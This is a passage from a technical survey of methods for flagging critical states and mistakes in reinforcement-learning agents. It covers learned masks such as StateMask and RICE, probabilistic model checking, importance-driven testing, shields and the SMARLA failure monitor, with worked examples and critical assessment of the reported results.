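where $L$ is the error of the prediction. The first term keeps the frames that $G$ needs, the second keeps their number small, and the third makes the discarded frames useless for predicting the return.

The test used a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.3% against states that people had labeled as critical. With only the first term it was 69.0%, because nearly every frame got a high score. Moments around opening a door scored 81 out of 100 if the agent had the key and 67 if it didn't, so the scores depended on what had happened earlier. However, the labels reflect what people thought was important rather than a measured effect on the return.

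In Pong, disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 highest-scoring frames lowered its win rate by 78 points. But when Liu and colleagues applied a scoring network trained on one agent to other agents, including some that differed only in how long they had trained, the win rate fell by only 31 to 40 points. Disturbing 30 random frames lowered it by 50 to 63 points. After they trained the network on recordings of several agents, disturbing the frames it selected lowered the win rate by 77 to 85 points. A reviewer who has trained such a network on one version of an agent should therefore test it again before using it on the next version.

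### StateMask

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the second network intervene during the run. At each step, this mask network takes the current state and outputs 0 or 1. The agent takes its own action if the output is 0, and a different, randomly chosen action if it is 1. A state's importance is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 there. The method needs a simulator and the agent's observations and actions, but not its network or value estimates.

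Pong shows why this should work. While the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, random moves do no harm. Just before the ball arrives, one random move can lose the point, so the mask has to keep the agent's own action.

The aim of training is for the masked agent to earn the same expected return as the original:

$$\min_\theta \; \big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi)\big|$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the original agent, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent combined with the mask, and $\eta$ is the expected return. A mask that never intervened would satisfy this perfectly, so the method also requires the mask to intervene in a minimum share of steps.

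A simple way to train the mask would be to raise the masked agent's return when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, but the return might then swing back and forth around the target. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap cannot grow if each update satisfies

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}$$

For example, if the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent earns 7, any new return between 7 and 13 is at least as close to 10. The training procedure approximates this rule:

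1. Run the original agent 500 times and average its returns.
2. Run the agent with the current mask, and record the states, the mask's outputs and the rewards.
3. Update the mask with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. Add a bonus, weighted by $w$, for intervening.
4. Update a multiplier $\lambda$, which grows when the masked agent's return exceeds the upper limit. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, step 3 lowers the return instead of raising it.

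Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Training steps ranged from 800 in CartPole to 80 million in the strategy game StarCraft II. The gap shrank steadily in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tried, and ended at an average of 5.2% of the original return.

A small gap doesn't show that the mask has found the right steps, because a mask that rarely intervenes can also produce one. In five of the games, including CartPole and StarCraft II, the weight $w$ was zero, so nothing in the update rewarded intervention. The scores therefore need a separate test.

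### The fidelity score

The test, which comes from EDGE, measures what happens when the agent loses control during the steps that supposedly matter most. The experimenter takes the top 10% to 40% of steps in a recorded run and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. The simulator replays the run up to that stretch, takes random actions throughout it, and then lets the agent finish. If the stretch has $l$ of the run's $L$ steps and the reward changes by $d$, out of a largest possible change of $d_{\max}$, the score is

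$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

The second term corrects for the length of the stretch, since a longer one usually changes the reward more. In a run of 100 steps, ten steps that change the reward by half the maximum get a score of $\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 1.6$. A single step that changes it by a tenth of the maximum gets a higher score, $\ln(0.1/0.01) \approx 2.3$, although its effect on the reward is only a fifth as large. The score is therefore easiest to interpret when the stretches have the same length, which this procedure doesn't ensure.

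StateMask had higher fidelity in all ten games and at every cut-off than three other methods: EDGE, the estimated value of the state, and the best action value minus the average. Cheng and colleagues attribute the second to Amir and Amir, who used the Q-gap, the best action value minus the worst. The comparison therefore doesn't show how StateMask would do against the Q-gap. StateMask's advantage over EDGE was especially clear in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, where episodes are long.

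People also tended to find the scores plausible. Of 41 participants who watched a simulated penalty shootout with the important steps marked, 71% preferred StateMask's choices when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker.

### Patching errors at flagged steps

If flagged steps include mistakes, changing the agent's actions there should raise its reward. Yu and colleagues tested this with an agent that mines cryptocurrency by withholding new blocks. They took the five states that AIRS flagged most often and replaced the agent's action with a random alternative in one state at a time. The average reward rose for two states, by 0.187 and 0.271, and fell for the other three, by 0.064, 0.240 and 0.443. The flagged decisions therefore mattered, but most of them were already good. Replacing the action in only the first two states raised the reward by 0.301.

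In another task, an agent that was supposed to take over a simulated computer network kept attacking machines it already controlled. AIRS flagged a step in the middle of one failed run. When the agent took a single random action at that step instead, it went on to take over the whole network, which is direct evidence that the flagged action mattered to the failure. Yu and colleagues traced the behavior to two bugs in the simulator's reward function, and the Microsoft team responsible for the simulator acknowledged them.

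The patching method in EDGE also uses random actions. It returns to the flagged steps of lost runs, tries random actions until one leads to a win, and stores the winning actions in a table for the agent to use later. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on the penalty shootout, it brought no improvement, whichever of four methods they used to flag the steps. In a race past a blocking opponent, the largest gain was 0.75 points. They instead replayed each run to the start of its most important stretch and continued training the agent from there.

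The table shows the gap in return for each game and the gains from this retraining. The gains are in percentage points of win rate, except in Pendulum, where they are in units of reward.

| Game | Gap in return | Gain with StateMask's flags | Best gain with another method's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Pendulum | 5.6% | 4.30 | 2.65 |
| Pong | 0.9% | 1.87 | 1.47 |
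| Race past a blocker | 2.6% | 2.42 | 1.07 |
| Penalty shootout | 7.8% | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| StarCraft II | 0.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Connect 4 | 2.1% | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.4% | 2.47 | 0.23 |
| Breakthrough | 11.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DouDizhu | 15.0% | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Most gains were small because the agents were already strong. Weaker agents improved much more, by 13.6 points in Pong, 37.6 in Connect 4 and 69.0 in the board game Breakthrough. But the choice of flags made little difference in Breakthrough, where the other three methods gained 65.8 to 68.8 points. Most of that improvement probably came from additional training. Checking this would require comparisons with ordinary further training and with restarts from random states, which the experiments did not include.

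### RICE

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, added both comparisons, simplified the mask's training and changed how the agent restarts. Their simplification rests on an assumption about the agent: in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. They prove that the masked agent then can't earn more than the original. The absolute value becomes unnecessary, and ordinary PPO can train the mask to maximize the reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each intervention:

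$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, a_t^m$$

where $a_t^m$ is 1 if the mask intervenes and 0 if it doesn't. In eight tasks, this mask had about the same fidelity as StateMask and took 16.8% less time to train on average.

However, the assumption rules out many of the mistakes a reviewer is looking for. At the repainted junction (D), the robot succeeds with probability 0.20, while a random action succeeds with probability 0.575. Suppose again that the robot's five situations are equally common. The robot has only two actions, so a random action that differs from its own must be the other one. The table shows the success rate for four possible masks.

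| States where the mask intervenes | Success rate | States it flags |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65.8% | all five |
| A and C | 65.0% | B, D, E |
| A, C and D | 80.0% | B, E |
| A, C, D and E | 66.6% | B |

With a bonus of 0.05 per intervention, RICE's objective favors the third mask. This mask doesn't intervene at the stairs (B) or the closing door (E), where the robot acts well, and it hides the robot's only mistake.

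StateMask's objective can also hide the mistake. The second and fourth masks both change the success rate by 0.8 points, but the fourth intervenes more often, so a bonus for intervening favors it. The harm from overriding the robot at the door almost cancels the benefit of overriding it at the repainted junction, and the mask flags neither. If the mask also intervened in 4.5% of visits to the stairs, the success rate would match the original exactly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that helpful and harmful steps in the same run can offset each other. Steps from different runs can too, because the objective uses the average return.

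Experiments in the StateMask paper also provide evidence against the simplified objective. Cheng and colleagues had tested a nearly identical design on weak agents and found poor fidelity. In Breakthrough, the gap in return was 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask. They concluded that the simplified mask had replaced the agent's mistakes with random actions and so won games the agent would have lost. The agents in *RICE* had trained until they stopped improving, so they may have come closer to meeting the assumption, but even such agents can occasionally make mistakes that are worse than random actions.

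### Restarting from flagged states

Once the mask is ready, Cheng and colleagues use it to continue training the agent. Each training episode begins at the most important state of a new run with probability $p$, and otherwise at the task's normal starting point. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which are those where a separate network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network.

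The table gives the average reward before and after further training. The last two columns use mixed starting points and the exploration bonus, and differ only in how the restart states were chosen.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Restarts only from flagged states | RICE with random states | RICE with flagged states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
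| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defense | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

RICE with flagged states did best in every task, but its advantage over random states varied widely. In the four simulated robot tasks (the first four in the table), random states gave 86% to 94% of the improvement that flagged states gave. In driving they gave only 21%, and in network defense they made the agent worse. Driving and network defense are therefore the best evidence that the mask finds states worth returning to.

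They are also the two tasks in which restarting only from flagged states, as in the StateMask experiments, left the agent worse than before. A case study of the malware task suggests that this training taught the agent to handle situations it seldom reached by itself. The agent's success rate was 33.8% at first and 38.8% after ordinary further training. After training only from flagged states, it succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began at such states but in 36.2% of normal runs. Mixing the starting points raised the success rate in normal runs to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%. Across the tasks, starting a quarter or half of the episodes from flagged states worked best.

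The scores also exposed a fault in the malware task's design. The agent often repeated an action several times and received similar rewards, but the mask scored only the first repetition as important. Cheng and colleagues found that the reward compared each new state with the start of the episode instead of the previous state. Correcting this and rescaling the rewards raised a newly trained agent's success rate from 42.2% to 72.0%, higher than RICE had reached under the old reward.

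Better performance after a restart doesn't prove that the flagged state contained a mistake. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so restarting there would teach it little. They suggest keeping only the flagged states where the agent still has something to learn, but do not test this. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, since Xinyu Xing co-authored *EDGE*, *AIRS*, *StateMask* and *RICE*.

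### From lower reward to a decisive step

If reward drops sharply when random actions replace the agent's own, the agent's actions were useful. Finding the step that decided a failure requires a different comparison, because a failed run may have no reward left to lose. In a game with only wins and losses, for example, random actions either leave a loss unchanged or turn it into a win.

The fidelity score counts such reversals because it uses the absolute change in reward, but they may be rare even at the decisive step. If only one of the Pong agent's six actions would have saved the point, a random action other than the agent's own has a one in five chance of being the right one. If saving the point takes three particular actions in a row, three random actions have a 1 in 216 chance of matching them. In a won run, one wrong move at the same moment may be enough to lose. An average over many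 runs therefore mostly shows where good decisions protect the reward. Cheng and colleagues found that StateMask also had the highest fidelity for weak agents in four games, but they did not report won and lost runs separately.

The mask's score also depends only on the state, so a state that occurs in both a won run and a lost one gets the same score in each, even if the agent acted well in one and badly in the other.

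Individual examples show that a mask can still find the right step. In one lost game of Connect 4, StateMask gave its highest score to the agent's second-to-last move. The rules of the game confirm that every possible last move then lost, and that playing a different column would have kept a chance of winning. The evidence from a driving example in *RICE* is weaker. The mask flagged a lane change that preceded a collision, and after retraining the car reached its destination safely. But retraining changed the whole policy, so the safe run doesn't show that a different action at that step alone would have prevented the collision. Replaying the original run with only that action changed would test this.

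In 2025, Clifford and colleagues found that some of their forced deviations did better than the original run. They did not test learned masks, but the result is a further reason to check whether the reward rises or falls, and not to assume that every important action is a good one.

Redundant decisions cause a different problem. If the robot again brakes twice before the stairs when once is enough, a mask can override either braking action without affecting the delivery, but not both. It will therefore tend to keep one and override the other, and chance differences in training may determine which. This is better than replacing one decision at a time, which gives both a score of zero, but a reviewer would still see only one of the two. The fidelity test would also count against this correct flag, because it randomizes the flagged braking action but leaves the other to the robot, which still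 stops in time and earns the same reward. Training several masks from different starting weights might reveal both actions, if some masks kept the first and others the second.

A mask can also learn only about states that come up during its training. Cheng and colleagues show this with an agent for Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. After a million training steps, the agent still often got stuck near the starting point, so the mask had no useful states to flag, and RICE worked no better than the exploration bonus alone.

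## Ranking states with a model of the environment

Mutant runs and learned masks can score only the states that occur during their runs. If all of the environment's states, the actions available in each and the probability of every transition are known, a computer can calculate the chance of failure from any state, including states the agent has never entered. This calculation has no sampling error because it doesn't rely on runs.

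### What known probabilities make possible

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes such a description (the model) and a property written in a formal language, such as "the robot never falls down the stairs". It computes the probability that the property holds from each state. One common procedure starts with no steps left, where the probability of staying safe is 0 if the robot has already fallen and 1 otherwise, and then adds one step at a time. With $n$ steps left, the probability after an action is the average of the next states' probabilities with $n-1$ steps left, weighted by how likely each state is. Choosing the best action at every step gives the highest probability that any policy can achieve, choosing the worst gives the lowest, and using the agent's own action gives the agent's probability.

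*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyzes a 717-state model of sepsis treatment built from the records of about 17,000 patients. The choice of policy makes a large difference in this model, with a survival probability of 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. One patient in eight dies even under the best policy, and those deaths don't count against a policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) compares policies written by language models with the same extremes.

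Checking a single policy takes less computation because only the states it can reach matter. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trained an agent to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. Starting from the initial state, the program looked up the policy's action and added only the states that could follow. It used 27,856 of the model's 156,579 states and found a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails within 20 years. The best possible policy reduces this to zero, so every failure in the model was avoidable. The deterioration rates are largely artificial, so the figures don't apply to real bridges.

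A model can also be used to calculate exactly what happens when the agent's inputs change. When Gross made the bridge policy act as if it were always in the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the plan, when a later collapse would no longer reduce its reward.

A policy can get good results in the model without having good reasons for its actions. The sepsis policy that Gross trained reached the maximum survival probability of 0.8751. Yet in 93.4% of states, its most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, not a measure of the patient's condition. This policy would have passed a check of outcomes alone, and so would the delivery robot at the junction by the stairs (B), which turns the right way because of the paint.

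### Importance-driven testing

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) classifies every state in the model while querying the policy on as few of them as possible. This includes states the agent would reach only after a disturbance or from a different starting point, which a check of only the reachable states leaves out.

They calculate two bounds on the probability of staying safe. The optimistic estimate, $e_{opt}(s)$, assumes that the agent takes the safest action in every state where its choice is still unknown. The pessimistic estimate, $e_{pes}(s)$, assumes that it takes the most dangerous one. The agent's true probability lies between them. The user sets a threshold $\delta$ for how probable safety must be, and the program then repeats these steps:

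1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Classify a state as safe if $e_{pes}(s) \ge \delta$ and as failing if $e_{opt}(s) < \delta$.
3. Rank the states and ask the policy for its action in the top $m$.
4. Delete all other actions in those states from the model.

It stops when the two estimates are close together in every state, or when it has used up its test budget. The ranking uses

$$\mathrm{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'} \big( e_{opt}(s,a) - e_{opt}(s,a') \big)$$

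where $e_{opt}(s,a)$ is the highest probability of staying safe that is still achievable after action $a$. This has the same form as the Q-gap, but the values come from the model, so the agent's misjudgments don't affect them. At the repainted junction (D), the robot's own Q-gap was 0.05, whereas a correct model gives 0.75.

We can use the delivery robot as a small example, assuming that each action in the five states ends the delivery, with the success probabilities given earlier. We add a sixth state, F, a corridor where the robot can either continue to the repainted junction (D) or take a detour that succeeds with probability 0.93. The safety property is that the delivery doesn't fail, the threshold is 0.90, and the program queries two states per round. Before the first query, the estimates are as follows.

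| State | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Classification | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | 0.99 | 0.98 | safe | 0.01 |
| B, junction by stairs | 0.98 | 0.10 | open | 0.88 |
| C, skidding | 0.15 | 0.12 | failing | 0.03 |
| D, repainted junction | 0.95 | 0.20 | open | 0.75 |
| E, closing door | 0.97 | 0.30 | open | 0.67 |
| F, corridor to D | 0.95 | 0.20 | open | 0.02 |

The program can classify A and C without querying the robot, because both actions are safe enough on the open floor and neither is safe enough in the skid.

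The first two queries go to B and D. The robot turns left in B, so both estimates there become 0.98 and B is safe. It turns right in D, so both become 0.20 and D is failing. Going straight on in the corridor now has an optimistic value of 0.20 instead of 0.95, while the detour still has 0.93, so the score of F rises from 0.02 to 0.73. The next two queries therefore go to F and E. If the robot goes straight on in F and waits in E, then F is failing and E is safe, and four queries have classified all six states.

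F scored low at first because the formula assumed that the robot would act well at the next junction. If the ranking were calculated only once, F would stay near the bottom. Recalculating it after each round extends the failing region backward from every mistake. Pranger and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, since a model with one action left per state describes the policy completely. They use experiments to show that it needs few queries.

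### A grid, a drone and a skier

The experiments use two baselines. One is the same procedure with randomly chosen queries. The other is random testing, which runs the agent from random states and records any violations.

The smallest task is a grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. Its 49 cells and the four directions the agent can face make 196 states. The agent must stay out of the lava with certainty. Pranger and colleagues first tested a policy whose training had always started from the same state. After 33 queries over five rounds, the program had classified 145 states as safe and 51 as failing. With random queries, it had to query nearly every state. Random testing found few of the failing states. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible, and the program showed this in a single round. This supports the point Frost and colleagues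 made about agents that always start in the same room.

In the drone task, a drone must have a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching its goal without hitting a building or leaving the area. The model has 25,517 states and represents wind as random noise. The policies came from a method designed to produce safe controllers. The table shows the number of states from which the policy fails the objective but another policy could meet it, and how long the program took with each way of choosing queries.

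| Wind noise | Avoidable failing states | Ranked queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

Random testing, with a budget of 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test, produced an average of 613 failed tests at noise level 0.75 and 1,120 at level 1.0. The policy was at fault in only 15 states, compared with the 613 failures. Some failed tests started in states where no policy could have prevented failure, and others in states that meet the objective, which tolerates a 5% chance of failure. The number of recorded crashes can therefore greatly overstate how many mistakes a policy makes.

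Reducing the number of queries matters less when each query is fast. In the 270-second drone run, querying the policy took 0.02 seconds in total. Querying all 25,517 states at once and checking the finished model once would give the same classification, probably in less time. Choosing queries carefully is more useful when each one requires a run of the agent or a test on a physical machine. The gain also depends on the policy. A variant of the method that tests for reward instead of safety was run on a 426-state map of part of Barcelona. For a policy that made mistakes at several crossings, it took 24.7 seconds with ranked queries and 36.8 seconds with random ones. For a policy without mistakes, both took about 9.8 seconds.

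The largest test was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states for the skier's position, tilt and speed. The skier had to avoid every tree and pole for 200 steps. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states into clusters and ran the agent from a random 20% of the states in each. They marked the whole cluster as failing if any run failed and as safe otherwise, whereas random testing gives results only for the states it starts from. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this needed up to five times fewer tests than testing states individually, roughly as expected from testing one state in five. The average total time fell from 127 to 86 minutes. Larger clusters needed more tests because they marked larger areas as failing, and the program then had to test around them. The agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

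Clustering removes the formal guarantee. Suppose a cluster has 25 states and the program tests five. If the agent fails from only one of the 25, there is an 80% chance that the tests miss it and the program labels all 25 safe. If a test finds it, the program labels the 24 safe states as failing too. Even with five failing states in the cluster, the tests miss all of them 29% of the time.

### A complete list of failure states

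Without clustering, the finished procedure classifies every state in the model. Testers usually don't know how many failures a flag has missed, but with this complete list they can calculate recall exactly. For example, a flag that marked 40 of the 51 failing states in the grid would have a recall of 0.78. One could also compute the Q-gap, an Ochiai score or a learned mask for the same 196 states and compare each with the list. Pranger and colleagues compared their ranking only with random choices, so their results don't show how well these scores, which take less computation, would do.

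The list is also independent of those scores, because it uses the agent's actions but not its value estimates. It would not be independent of a flag that uses the model's own values.

Before using the list, a reviewer has to separate failures the policy caused from those it couldn't prevent. The policy couldn't prevent a failure if the state's optimistic estimate was already below the threshold before the first query. In the robot example, states C, D and F fail. The robot couldn't prevent the skid (C), so the failures it caused are D and F.

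If someone corrects the robot's choice at the repainted junction (D), the corridor (F) also becomes safe, because going straight on then leads to success with probability 0.95. To find the mistake itself, one can judge each action assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. By this standard, going straight on in F is acceptable, but turning right in D is not, because a better action was available. A reviewer looking for faulty decisions should therefore flag only D, while someone deciding when to take control from the robot would want an alarm in F too.

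### Explaining which actions are too risky

The safety filter whose decisions Rieder and colleagues explain judges actions in this way. They took its design from a 2020 paper by Jansen and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, and added the explanations, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Over $h$ steps, the risk of an action is

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$$

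where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and the risk of $s'$ assumes the safest behavior from then on. The filter, known as a shield, stands between the agent and the environment. It allows every action whose risk is at most the threshold $\epsilon$. In a dangerous state, where no action meets the threshold, it allows only the least risky one.

With a threshold of 0.1, a shield would override the delivery robot only at the repainted junction (D). If the robot's five original situations are equally common, this override raises its success rate from 65.8% to 80.8%. A record of the shield's overrides would also be a good flag for mistakes. Here it marks only D, so its precision and recall are both 1 if the model is correct.

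Such a record can still miss risks that build up over many steps. Suppose the robot passes ten wet patches, each with a safe way around it, and crossing a patch carries a 7.5% risk of a fall. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows every crossing, but if the robot always crosses, the chance of at least one fall is $1 - 0.925^{10}$, or about 54%. Calculating the risk under the policy would reveal the problem.

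A shield is usually a large table of allowed actions that nobody can read. Rieder and colleagues explain it with three kinds of tree:

- A decision tree for states asks simple questions, such as how far away the nearest obstacle is, and ends in one of the four risk categories. It reproduces the model's categories without error.
- A decision tree for actions covers the states that end at the same point of the first tree. It shows which actions the shield allows there.
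- An execution tree shows what could happen after a forbidden action if the agent then acted as safely as possible. The program adds the most probable failing runs until their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

In one example, a car is 4 meters from an obstacle and its operator asks why it is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 meters. The second shows that only braking is safe below 5 meters. The third shows that after one more step at the same speed, the car would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked. In Frozen Lake, an execution tree shows that the agent is not allowed to move north from a certain tile because the failing runs have a combined probability of 0.08, which is above the threshold of 0.075.

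They used the number of nodes in a tree as their measure of how easy the explanations are to understand. The table compares their trees with the original shield and with a single tree for the whole shield. The figures for action trees are averages.

| Environment | Entries in shield | Single tree | State tree | Action trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
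| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the explanation helped most on the highways with variable speed. With fixed speed, the single tree was already small. Some trees were larger than the averages suggest, including an action tree with 81 nodes on the two-lane highway with variable speed. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the largest highway, with just under 70 nodes for the state tree and an average of 36 for the action trees.

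In random Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 by 50 tiles, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid but grew when holes covered 20%, because neighboring holes made it harder to tell critical states from dangerous ones. Small trees also depend on someone supplying useful questions, such as how far away the nearest hole is in each direction.

Rieder and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, leaving a user study to future work. A tree with nine nodes is probably easier to follow than a table with thousands of entries, but that doesn't mean a reviewer would make better decisions with it. The trees also describe the environment's dangers rather than the agent's habits. For the robot, they would show that turning right at junction D is dangerous, but not that the robot turns right because of the paint.

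### What can go wrong with the model

All these guarantees hold only for the model. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield was supposed to allow no risk, but Rieder and colleagues still recorded a few crashes during training because the model didn't match the simulator exactly. The sepsis model may also differ from reality, because its probabilities reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012 and its states are groups of similar patients. Gross repeats a warning from the model's developers against using it to guide medical practice.

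A feature missing from the model can hide the fault a reviewer is looking for. Suppose the model of the building records where the stairs are but not which way the floor markings lead. To find out what the robot would do at a junction, the program has to show it a picture, which must contain some marking. If every picture follows the pattern from training, with the marking leading away from the stairs, the robot always turns correctly and the program labels every such junction safe, including D. Queries can reveal the problem only if the model includes the marking's direction as a separate feature.

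Adding features makes the model larger, often many times larger. In the bridge example, each bridge has ten possible conditions and four maintenance actions, and the model of three bridges has almost 51 million transitions. A fourth bridge would multiply the combinations of conditions by ten and raise the number of joint actions from 64 to 256, before budget limits. For agents with cameras, someone must again reduce the images to a few discrete features first.

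The safety property also has to cover everything the reviewer cares about. Without a shield, the Frozen Lake agents that Rieder and colleagues trained stayed in the safe area near the start and never learned to reach the goal. A test that only checked whether they avoided the holes would have found few failures. A property for the delivery robot should likewise require that the parcel arrives, because otherwise a robot that parks in a corner would pass.

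These methods also limit how the agent can choose its actions. Importance-driven testing deletes every action except the one the policy takes, so it doesn't work for policies that choose at random, though Pranger and colleagues plan to extend it to such policies. The checks by Gross assume that an action depends only on the current state. An agent with a memory can act differently in the same state, so the model would have to include the relevant history, which further increases the number of states. When nobody can model the environment this fully, the alternatives are to learn warning signs from recorded failures or to search for new failures in a simulator.

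## Failure predictors and searches for failures

A reviewer without a full model of the environment can still run the agent and record how it fails. A program can learn from these records to predict failures while the agent is running, which is the main alternative to flagging states from explanations. Reviewers can also test either method on the recorded failures. But a good agent rarely fails, so reviewers usually have to search deliberately to find enough failures.

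### A running probability of violation

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that estimates at every step how likely a run is to end in a safety violation. It needs the agent's Q-values, but not its network or a model of the environment.

1. Run the trained agent from many starting points and label each run as safe or unsafe.
2. Group states in which the agent has similar Q-values. Two states belong together if $\lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$ is the same in both for every action $a$. The brackets mean rounding up, and $d$ sets how coarse the groups are.
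3. Describe each run by a list of ones and zeros that shows which groups it has visited.
4. Train a random forest, which is a set of decision trees, to tell unsafe runs from safe ones. The average of the trees' answers is the probability of a violation.
5. During a new run, update the list and the probability at every step, and raise an alarm when the probability reaches a threshold.

In CartPole, the grouping reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups. The list ignores the order of visits, and a group stays on the list once the run has visited it. The alarm therefore applies to the run so far. To flag a single state, one could choose the one where the probability first reaches the threshold.

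This can improve on the Q-gap, as the delivery robot example shows. At the repainted junction (D), the robot's mistaken estimates were 0.60 for left and 0.65 for right. With $d = 0.1$, these round up to 6 and 7, while the estimates at the junction by the stairs (B) round up to 10 and 1. D therefore gets its own group. If the recorded runs include enough repainted junctions, the forest can learn that runs through this group usually fail, even though the Q-gap in D is only 0.05.

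The method works less well when the robot is confidently wrong. Suppose its estimates in D are 0.10 for left and 0.95 for right. It would have similar estimates at a normal junction with the stairs on the left, where turning right is correct. Both junctions then fall into the same group, and the monitor can't distinguish them by their Q-values.

For the alarm, Zolfagharian and colleagues compare a threshold of 50% with the upper end of a confidence interval around the forest's average:

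$$\bar P(t) \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trees and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. If 100 trees average 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the upper end is 0.52 and the alarm goes off. If 1,000 trees have the same average and standard deviation, the upper end is 0.48 and the alarm doesn't go off. Adding trees narrows the interval, so it shouldn't be read as the likely range of the true risk.

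### Three environments and their warning times

The table shows the results for 1,000 test runs in each environment. A violation meant crossing the left border in Mountain Car, leaving the track in CartPole, and colliding with another vehicle in highway driving.

| Environment | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning (steps) | Shortest warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
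| CartPole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

The precision and recall that Zolfagharian and colleagues emphasize look better, at 96.3% and 96.6% after step 10 in highway driving. These figures average the results for safe and unsafe runs, weighted by the number of runs of each kind. Weighted recall equals accuracy, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a weighted recall of 94.1%, because 941 of the 1,000 runs were safe.

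For violations alone, recall in highway driving was 40/59, or 0.68. Precision was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how many of the 19 missed collisions had also triggered an alarm at some point. Recall was 1 in both Mountain Car and CartPole, with precision of 0.99 and 0.90 respectively.

On the highway, the alarm came with 44.6% of the run left on average, but this was only three steps. The collisions it predicted happened about seven steps into the run on average, so accuracy after step 10 is of little use for judging most of these predictions. Counting how often a run visited each group, instead of only whether it did, lengthened the average warning to 4.0 steps but increased false alarms from 46 to 67.

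A stricter rule, which waits for the lower end of the interval to reach the threshold, removed all 11 false alarms in CartPole but shortened the average warning to 83.4 steps and the shortest to 8. On the highway, it removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms, since a different cut-off can't help much when a monitor's scores don't separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

Even a long warning helps only if someone can still prevent the failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every run continue after the alarm, so they measured how early the alarm came but not how many violations acting on it could have prevented. Measuring that would require handing control to a backup policy at each alarm and counting the violations that still occurred.

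### Learning from weaker agents

SMARLA's training data contained between 215 and 279 unsafe runs per environment. An agent that fails once in 110,000 runs would need more than 23 million runs to produce even 215. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied such an agent, a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet, and trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often.

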